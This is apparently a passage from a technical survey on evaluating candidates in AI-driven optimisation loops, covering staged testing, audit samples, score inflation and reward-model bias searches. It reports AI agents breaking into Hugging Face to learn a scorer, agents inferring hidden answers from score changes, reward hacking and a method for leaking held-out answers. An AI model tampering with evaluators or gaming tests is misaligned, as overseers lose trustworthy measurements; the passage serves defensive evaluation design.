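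Grounded rewards can also be too rare to learn from. Li and colleagues trained simulated robot hands on ten tasks such as catching, stacking and pouring. When only success was rewarded, the hands succeeded in 1.4% of attempts on average, because they almost never did anything that earned a reward. An LLM agent then wrote reward functions that gave credit for progress, and average success rose to 91.8%. The agent's search still scored every reward function by how often the trained hands succeeded, and used this grounded score to decide which one to keep.

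Comparing candidates also takes more attempts when success is rare. Suppose one candidate succeeds twice as often as another, and a designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The designer needs about 55 attempts with each candidate if the success rates are 25% and 50%, but about 2,300 if they are 1% and 2%.

Some tests are too dangerous to run in the real world. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searched for a reward function that would teach a robot to cross a crowd. The last stage of the search called for 24 full training runs, each followed by 500 test journeys, all in a simulator. If every version had collided with someone in 4.5% of journeys, as the final robot did, the tests alone would have caused about 540 collisions in a real crowd. Drug developers can't avoid testing on people, but they limit the risk by starting small, with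 an average of 51 patients in a Phase 1 trial.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently did so to learn how the scorer worked, according to an investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research. The evaluator, its test cases and its records should be kept on a separate system that the optimiser can't inspect or alter, to prevent tampering.

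Building and guarding a second system costs money, and hiding too much from the optimiser makes the search worse. Li and colleagues let their agent read the results of all its past tests, including error messages, but did not let it edit them or start a test itself. Taking away the full records and leaving only a limited memory did more damage on every task than deleting the agent's own notes. Access to results can still leak information about the evaluator, as when Anthropic's agents worked out hidden answers from changes in their scores.

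### Cheap tests first

*Staged testing* reduces the time a search takes by running the slowest test only on candidates that do well on faster ones. If a loop has 1,000 candidates and a full test takes ten hours, fully testing them all would take 10,000 hours. Instead, the loop can give every candidate a one-minute test, give the best 100 a 30-minute test, and fully test the best ten of those.

| Test | Candidates | Time for each | Total |
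|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1,000 | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Medium | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| Full | 10 | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| *All three* | | | *167 hours* |

The search now takes a sixtieth as many hours, but it may discard the best candidate before the full test. If the quick and medium tests each keep that candidate with probability 0.7, it reaches the full test 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Using the same 167 hours to run full tests on 16 randomly chosen candidates would include the best one only 1.6% of the time.

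A quick test doesn't have to be very accurate to keep the best candidate with probability 0.7. A correlation of just over 0.5 between scores and true values is enough if both are normally distributed and the test keeps one candidate in ten. Keeping 200 candidates instead of 100 after the quick test would raise the probability to about 0.85. If the medium test then kept 20 of those 200, and had a 0.7 probability of keeping the best candidate when it was among them, the best candidate would reach the full test about 60% of the time. The search would take 317 hours.

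The 49% figure also holds only if the two screening tests make unrelated errors. If both use small models, a candidate that passes one will usually pass the other, so the best candidate may survive more often on average. But the tests will always reject a method that helps only large models. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026), which evolves the parts of an optimisation algorithm, takes a similar risk. It first tries each part on small problems and gives the full test only to those that rank in the top 20% of all parts tried so far. The 3-SAT search also started with small problems.

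An early test rejects no acceptable candidates if it checks only for a requirement they must all meet. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a choice among 13 model configurations for a machine with one camera. An afternoon of reading specifications and 32 minutes of processor time ruled out models that needed six cameras or a laser sensor, and one that needed more than 70 gigabytes of memory. The longest check in the procedure takes up to a day of processor time per model.

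Drug trials are staged tests too. At Sertkaya and Berger's success rates, 216 of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase 1 go on to Phase 3. Stopping the other 784 early saves about $70 billion in Phase 3 costs, but nobody finds out how many of them would have worked.

Zheng and colleagues propose an even quicker first stage, in which an LLM reads a new database program and decides whether to benchmark it at all. Benchmarking a poor program wastes four hours, but skipping a good one loses an improvement. Suppose an improvement is worth G hours of benchmarking, and a program has probability p of being one. Benchmarking is worthwhile if pG is greater than 4. If G is 100, the LLM should skip a program only when p is below 4%. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether LLMs can estimate p reliably.

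### Half the tests for a similar result

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared staged and full testing of *scaffolds*, programs that organise an AI agent's calls to a language model and its use of tools. The researchers used two search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks, with three runs of each combination. Each search proposed 80 scaffolds, and a full test ran a scaffold on 300 tasks.

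In an ordinary staged test, or *cascade*, every scaffold ran on 20% of the tasks, and only those that scored as high as the top quarter ran on the rest. Luo and colleagues' method, EvalAlloc, uses separate evaluations to guide the search and to choose the winner. During the search, the first ten scaffolds run on all 300 tasks and later ones on 60. Afterwards, a knockout tests the scaffolds on 30, 60, 120 and then 300 tasks, keeping the best 30, 15, 8 and then one. The knockout reuses results from the search, so it runs each scaffold only on tasks that scaffold hasn't already done.

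| Method | ShinkaEvolve: cost | ShinkaEvolve: score | AdaEvolve: cost | AdaEvolve: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing | 84% | 69.7 | 99% | 70.9 |
| Cascade | 47% | 69.5 | 56% | 70.1 |
| EvalAlloc | 44% | 70.8 | 46% | 72.3 |
| Knockout only, no scores during the search | 22% | 67.8 | 23% | 64.0 |

The scores are average percentages on separate test tasks. Costs are percentages of the evaluation needed to run every proposal on all 300 tasks, with broken programs counted as zero. EvalAlloc's lead over full testing is small compared with the variation between runs, so the results support only the claim that it scores about as well with about half the testing. On ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc needed 52% as many evaluation runs as full testing but 65% as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), partly because better scaffolds tend to use more tokens per task. On AdaEvolve,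 the two shares were nearly equal, at 47% and 45%.

The smaller tests were poor at telling similar scaffolds apart. When two scaffolds scored within three percentage points of each other on the full set of 300 tasks, a 60-task test ranked them correctly 73% of the time if both ran on largely the same, carefully chosen tasks, and 63% of the time if each ran on its own random tasks.

Sharing tasks helps because two scaffolds often succeed and fail on the same ones. If their results on one task have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c, the difference between their average scores on k shared tasks has variance

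(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)/k.

When each scaffold is tested on its own random tasks, the covariance term is zero. Suppose two scaffolds each succeed half the time, and their results on shared tasks have a correlation of 0.8. With 60 tasks per scaffold, the standard deviation of the difference in their success rates is 9.1 percentage points on separate tasks and 4.1 on shared ones. Separate tasks would give the same precision only with 300 per scaffold. However, reusing the same tasks throughout a search can add bias, as with any fixed sample.

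### EvoNav: three ways to score a reward function

Zhao and colleagues applied staged testing to the robot in the crowd. To find out how good a reward function is, they had to train a robot with it, so they made most of their revisions using cheaper tests. An LLM wrote eight reward functions and revised them in three stages:

1. **Recorded journeys.** Each reward function ranks ten recorded journeys in each of 100 scenes. Its score is how closely the ranking matches one based on simple rules, which put success ahead of progress and progress ahead of collisions. This stage has ten rounds, each taking only minutes, and trains no robots.
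2. **Short training.** Each reward function trains a small network for 8,000 steps. The LLM sees how the robot did on 50 short journeys and edits the function. There are 16 rounds.
3. **Full training.** Each reward function trains the full network for ten million steps and gets 500 test journeys. There are three rounds.

| Reward function | Reached the goal | Hit someone | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
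| Designed by people | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| After recorded journeys | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| After short training | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| After full training | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Short training produced most of the gain in success. Full training added only 0.3 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Collisions fell by 1.4 points while timeouts rose by 1.0, so the extra training seems mainly to have made the robot more cautious.

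EvoNav's search took 9.2 hours of processor time and cost $4.81, including LLM fees. CARD, an earlier automated method, took 36 hours, cost $18.02 and reached a success rate of 91.4%. EvoNav saves money by making 26 of its 29 rounds of revision without full training. Unlike the search with 1,000 candidates, it doesn't eliminate candidates between stages, so all eight reward functions from one stage go on to the next.

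Zhao and colleagues argue that the low-compute stages predict the results of full training, because the candidates' scores have a similar distribution at every stage. This is weak evidence, since a test that ranked the candidates in exactly the wrong order could produce the same distribution. The improvement after each stage is better evidence that the low-compute tests were useful, but it doesn't show how often they would have rejected the best candidate if the search had used them to eliminate candidates.

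### Simulators and surrogates

A simulator, like the one Google used for its data centres, runs the candidate but uses a model to predict the consequences. In Zhao and colleagues' simulator, the simulated people avoid one another but don't react to the robot. A real pedestrian might step aside where a simulated one would walk into the robot, or might hesitate because the robot's movements are confusing. The simulator could therefore underrate a robot that people find easy to avoid and overrate one that confuses them.

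A *learned surrogate* is a model that predicts a candidate's score from earlier results without running the candidate. It is less grounded than a simulator because the candidate's behaviour has no effect on the prediction. Its predictions are also least reliable for candidates unlike those already tested, which are often the ones whose scores would most help the search.

An evaluator can use a surrogate for only part of the score. EvalAlloc runs a scaffold on 60 tasks, and a statistical model uses those results to predict how it would do on the other 240. Predictions can therefore determine which scaffolds the search builds on and which reach the end of the knockout. But EvalAlloc runs the last eight on all 300 tasks, so it chooses the winner among them using only measured results.

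Raghavendra and colleagues use checklists to judge bug fixes without measuring them at all, although an agent explores the existing code before writing each checklist. Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote 16 fixes for each of 500 bugs, and different evaluators were used to pick one fix per bug. The software projects' own tests, which the evaluators never saw, determined whether the choice was correct. Picking at random solved 22.6% of the bugs, and a perfect evaluator would have solved 51.4%. The checklists solved 40.6%, and tests written by an agent solved 33.6%. The agent's tests were more grounded because they ran code, but they weren't guaranteed to run properly or to separate good fixes from bad ones. Combining the tests with the checklists worked better than using either alone.

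The checklists were also biased, because they sometimes specified where in the code to make the change. Correct fixes made elsewhere scored lower, including some by the projects' human developers. A model has little opportunity to exploit such errors when the checklists are used only to choose among 16 fixes. Raghavendra and colleagues have not yet used them as a training reward, and expect reward hacking to be one of the difficulties if they do.

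## How can bias be found and reduced, and what does that cost?

The software projects' own tests revealed the bias in the bug-fix checklists by showing which fixes were correct. A designer who lacks the resources to test every candidate this way can still test a few. This *audit sample* shows how wrong the main evaluator is, and simple arithmetic turns the result into a correction.

### Correcting an average

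Suppose a cheap evaluator scores all N candidates, and the designer measures the true value of n of them, drawn at random. The average true value of all the candidates is then approximately

(average cheap score of all N) + (average of true value minus cheap score over the n audited).

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its current name and extended it from averages to other statistics. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

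Say an LLM judge estimates the chance that each of 10,000 programs works, and its estimates average 0.72. Full tests of 200 random programs show that it is too generous by 0.09 on average, so the corrected figure is 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63. The standard error is

√(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences and σ_f that of the cheap scores. If these are 0.30 and 0.40, the standard error is about 0.022. The 200 full tests alone, with a standard deviation of 0.48, would give 0.034. Reaching 0.022 without the judge would take about 490 full tests, so a biased judge has saved nearly 300 of them.

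The saving depends on how much the judge's error varies, not on its average size. A judge that overrates every program by exactly 0.3 is as useful here as a perfect one, but an erratic judge can make the estimate worse. With the standard deviations above, the corrected estimate is more precise than the audits alone only if the judge's scores and the true values have a correlation of at least about 0.42. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this problem by multiplying the judge's score by a number λ in both parts of the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the audits alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for choosing the number of audits in advance.

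*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for using the method. The audited cases must come from the same population as the rest, and the evaluator being audited must not have been trained on them. In the paper's study of house prices, breaking the second condition made the confidence intervals too narrow. An optimisation loop tends to break the first because its candidates change as the search proceeds, so it needs new audits along the way.

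### The winner needs its own audit

The correction applies to the average, so it is little help in judging any one candidate. A random audit would probably miss a rare exploit, like the one-in-10,000 trick described earlier, even though a loop that keeps the top scorer would select it.

The designer could instead audit the 100 top scorers and a random 100 of the other 9,900. Suppose the judge overrates the first group by 0.40 and the second by 0.087. Weighting each figure by its group's share of the candidates gives 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.087 = 0.09, so the corrected average is 0.63, as before. Without the weights, the correction would be 0.24 and the corrected average would be 0.48, which is badly wrong. The standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.030 because only 100 audits now cover the other 9,900 candidates. For a loop that will keep only top scorers, the larger error is usually acceptable.

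### How inflated is a winning score?

If the error is only noise, a designer can correct the winner's score without an audit. Suppose candidates' scores average 60 with a variance of 16, and scoring some of them twice shows that noise accounts for 4 of the 16. Real differences between candidates then account for the other three-quarters, so a winner that scored 70 has an estimated true score of about 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 67.5. This correction requires only a few repeated scorings, but it assumes normal distributions and does not correct bias.

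Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated how reporting the best of several variants inflates scores. In the simulation, two teams tested variants of their systems on the same 500 questions, and each reported its best score. Every variant had the same true accuracy, about 60%. One team always tried three variants, while the other tried between three and 50.

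| Variants the second team tried | Its best score was too high by | How often it beat the first team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The growth roughly matches the best-of-n calculation. In this simulation, chance moves one variant's score relative to the others by about 1.9 points. The expected maximum m is 0.85 for three draws and 2.25 for 50, and multiplying each by 1.9 gives 1.6 and 4.3 points.

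Their remedy starts after the search ends and needs questions that the search never used. It randomly splits these questions in half. The first half determines each shortlisted variant's weight, and the second half supplies the scores for the weighted average. It repeats this with new splits and averages the results. In the simulation, five splits kept the bias within 0.4 points however many variants the team had tried. Going from one split to five narrowed the confidence interval by 22%, and going to ten narrowed it by only another 4%. The extra splits reuse the same answers, so the main burden is obtaining the fresh questions.

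The method estimates the performance of a weighted mixture of variants, whereas most designers would deploy only the best one. In the experiments with real models, a variant with 40% accuracy got only 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%, so the estimate was close to a plain average of the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with fresh-data results for the rule it was meant to describe, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's ordinary score and 0.24 for repeated splitting. The simulation shows how large the inflation can become when variants are equally good, but real variants often differ in quality, so chance has less effect on which one wins.

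### Why held-out tests wear out

Each choice based on a held-out score leaks a little information about the hidden answers into the candidates, and after enough choices the total is substantial.

Suppose an agent that knows nothing submits many sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set scores 50%, give or take 1.6 points. If a set scores below 50%, the agent reverses all the answers in it. The sets then score about 51.3% on average, and a majority vote scores about 60% on the test with 100 sets and about 69% with 400. The agent still scores 50% on new questions.

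A team that keeps whichever changes raise the held-out score extracts the same information unintentionally, but more slowly. How much leaks depends on the ratio of submissions to questions, so a test with 4,000 questions would withstand 1,600 submissions as well as the smaller test withstands 400. Ten submissions to the smaller test would reveal only enough for a score of about 53%, which fits the finding that only a very strict cap restrained Anthropic's agents. An evaluator can also return less information, for example by reporting a new score only when it beats the old one by three points, but then smaller real gains go undetected.

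### What other remedies remove

Larger tests and strict caps protect the hidden answers, but they don't help if the test was biased from the start.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Effects of outside causes | Faults in the measure itself | Running the old version alongside the new one |
| Several different evaluators | Errors they don't share | Errors they share | Another scoring for each evaluator |
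| Limit on submissions | Most leakage of test answers | Bias in the test | Less feedback for the search |
| Automated bias search | Nothing until someone fixes what it finds | Biases the reference judge shares | Many calls to a strong judge |
| Updated evaluator | Exploits visible in recent candidates | Exploits nobody recognises | Slower training and changing scores |

A randomised comparison needs about four times as many website visitors as comparing a new design with a well-measured past average, because half the visitors have to see the old design and its average now has sampling error too. Testing several new designs against one shared control group reduces the number of visitors needed per design.

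Adding evaluators helps only as far as their errors differ. If k judges have biases with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of their average bias is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.6, averaging five judges costs five times as much as using one and reduces the variance by 32%. An unlimited number would reduce it by only 40%, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that judges share. Consensus among similar objectives has the same weakness.

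Using different scoring methods may help more than adding similar judges. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same texts in several ways on a scale from 0 to 1. Texts that cited invented authorities averaged 0.71 for general quality and 0.96 on a checklist of requirements, but only 0.42 when the evaluator deducted points for flaws. Each type of text had only 20 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Averaging these three scores gives 0.70, which hides the fault, whereas letting a serious flaw cap the total would expose it.

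### Searching for biases automatically

Changing one feature of an answer and holding the rest constant, as in a randomised comparison, can also show which features a reward model rewards. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models rewrite answers so that each pair differed in one feature, such as a list or a closing phrase. They counted a feature as a bias if adding it raised the reward on average and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually chose the version without it.

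The search for such features is itself an optimisation loop. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM sampled answers with their rewards and asked it to suggest features that might explain the high scores. They tested each suggestion on pairs of answers, kept the most promising ones and asked the LLM for variations. To guard against chance findings, they then retested the remaining features on new questions, using pairs written by three different models.

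They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a ranking of reward models at the time, using questions on 20 topics. The search produced 17 candidate biases on seven of the topics, and ten held up on unseen data. For questions about political opinions, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The loop had started with spelling mistakes, because one sampled answer contained a typo, and had then tried repeated words. Both lowered the reward, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it.

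A more worrying finding for training is that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a made-up quotation from a named official when users asked about events that never happened. When the researchers then added invented details to answers, the reward rose by 2.52 points on average, though Claude preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

A developer can run this search before any training, when a bias is still easy to fix. But a model trained on the reward may never discover triple spacing, because it almost never writes that way. The search also tends to miss features that are very rare or very common in the sampled answers. Because Claude supplies the standard of comparison, the search can't reveal a bias that Claude shares. Fees for using Claude were the main expense and the reason the study covered only one family of reward models.

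*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes a test that needs neither a stronger judge nor correct answers. The judge has to label an item and produce a similar one with the same label. A checking program then randomly chooses whether to compare the criteria the two items meet or their structure. According to the proof, a judge that lacks the labelling rule passes r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, or 1 in 64 for three rounds. In an experiment with strings of zeros and ones, OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81% of items with the right rules and 28% with the wrong ones. The method is designed for yes-or-no labels and a written list of criteria. A biased judge can therefore still pass if the list leaves out something that matters, as many rubrics do.

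### An evaluator that changes during training

A search before training can't find exploits that only a later version of the model will produce. Li and colleagues therefore let the reward change while they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on writing and role-play. Training began with one general rubric. Every five steps, an AI agent read recent answers with their scores, looked for faults in the scoring and proposed several repairs. A repair could change the criteria, how each was scored or how the scores were combined. The system rescored the same answers under each proposal and adopted the best one, or kept the current reward if none was better.

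The table compares the results with those for fixed rubrics. Quality is the average score from three LLM judges, and the hacking rate is the percentage of outputs that showed any of a list of known tricks. The agent that repaired the reward was never given this list.

| Reward | Writing: quality | Writing: hacking rate | Role-play: quality | Role-play: hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
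| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Updated every five steps | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

The Qwen team's monitor experiment left open whether updating an evaluator helps or whether a good fixed one would do as well. Li and colleagues tested this by using the final version of the updated reward, unchanged, for a whole new training run. Quality was 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play. Updating the reward during training had given slightly better writing and much better role-play. However, the final version had been fitted to the faults of a trained model and may have guided an untrained one poorly, so a fixed reward designed for the whole run could do better.

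Each training step took 801 seconds, compared with 511 for the single fixed rubric. Over 120 steps, that adds nearly ten hours. The agent's repairs took only about 49 of the extra 290 seconds. The rest came mainly from scoring answers with a more elaborate reward.

Updating an evaluator also makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. This matters little in training that compares answers to the same question at the same moment. But a program search that keeps past candidates in a database would have to rescore them after every update, or it could retain old candidates because of scores that the updated evaluator would not give them.

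The updates in this experiment also relied on an LLM's judgement of what counts as a fault, so they were no more grounded than the reward they repaired. If that judgement is biased, repeated updates could strengthen the bias. Chen and colleagues argue that the safety stakes are highest in systems that change their own evaluators without human review. An audit sample measured outside the loop would show whether each update had brought the scores closer to the true values.

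### Dividing a fixed budget

Audits, repeated scoring and new candidates all compete for the same money. Suppose a loop has 1,200 minutes of computing time, a cheap score takes one minute and a full measurement takes 20. One way to divide the time is as follows:

1. **Pilot (176 minutes).** Draw eight candidates at random, score each twice and measure each fully. Half the average squared difference between the two scorings estimates the noise variance. Any consistent gap between the scores and the full measurements is bias.
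2. **Search (1,000 minutes).** Score many candidates cheaply, measure the top scorers fully and keep the one with the best full measurement.
3. **Final check (20 minutes).** Measure the winner once more and report only this result, because the best of several measurements is likely to be too high.

The second step is a staged test, and the designer must decide how to divide the testing between the stages. The next table uses the assumptions of the earlier best-of-n example, with noise of variance 1 and exact full measurements. The last column also includes an average of one exploit per 1,000 candidates.

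| Candidates | Cheap scores for each | Top scorers measured fully | Winner's true value, noise only | Winner's true value, noise and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| 250 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 900 | 1 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 800 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 600 | 1 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 2 | 20 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 40 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Using a fifth of the time for ten full measurements raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 3.0 even when there are no exploits, because the quick score doesn't distinguish the top scorers that are good from those that were lucky. When there are exploits, the same ten measurements turn a failed search into a successful one. Any number from ten to 20 works about equally well, so a rough pilot is enough to choose how to divide the time.

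Repeated scoring no longer helps once the loop fully measures its top scorers, because those measurements already correct for noise where it matters most. Even with a noise standard deviation of 3, measuring the top 20 would give about 2.5 whether the loop scored 600 candidates once, 300 twice or 150 four times. This example ignores the resources needed to produce candidates, and repeated scoring becomes more attractive if producing each one takes substantial resources.

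The length of a full measurement affects how the loop should divide its time between scoring and measuring more than the noise does. If each measurement takes 100 minutes, the loop could score 500 candidates and measure five, for a true value of about 2.7. Using all the time for quick scores would give 2.5, or 1.3 if there are exploits. A loop that builds on its winners should make these measurements before a winner becomes a parent, so that it doesn't pass an exploit on to the next generation.
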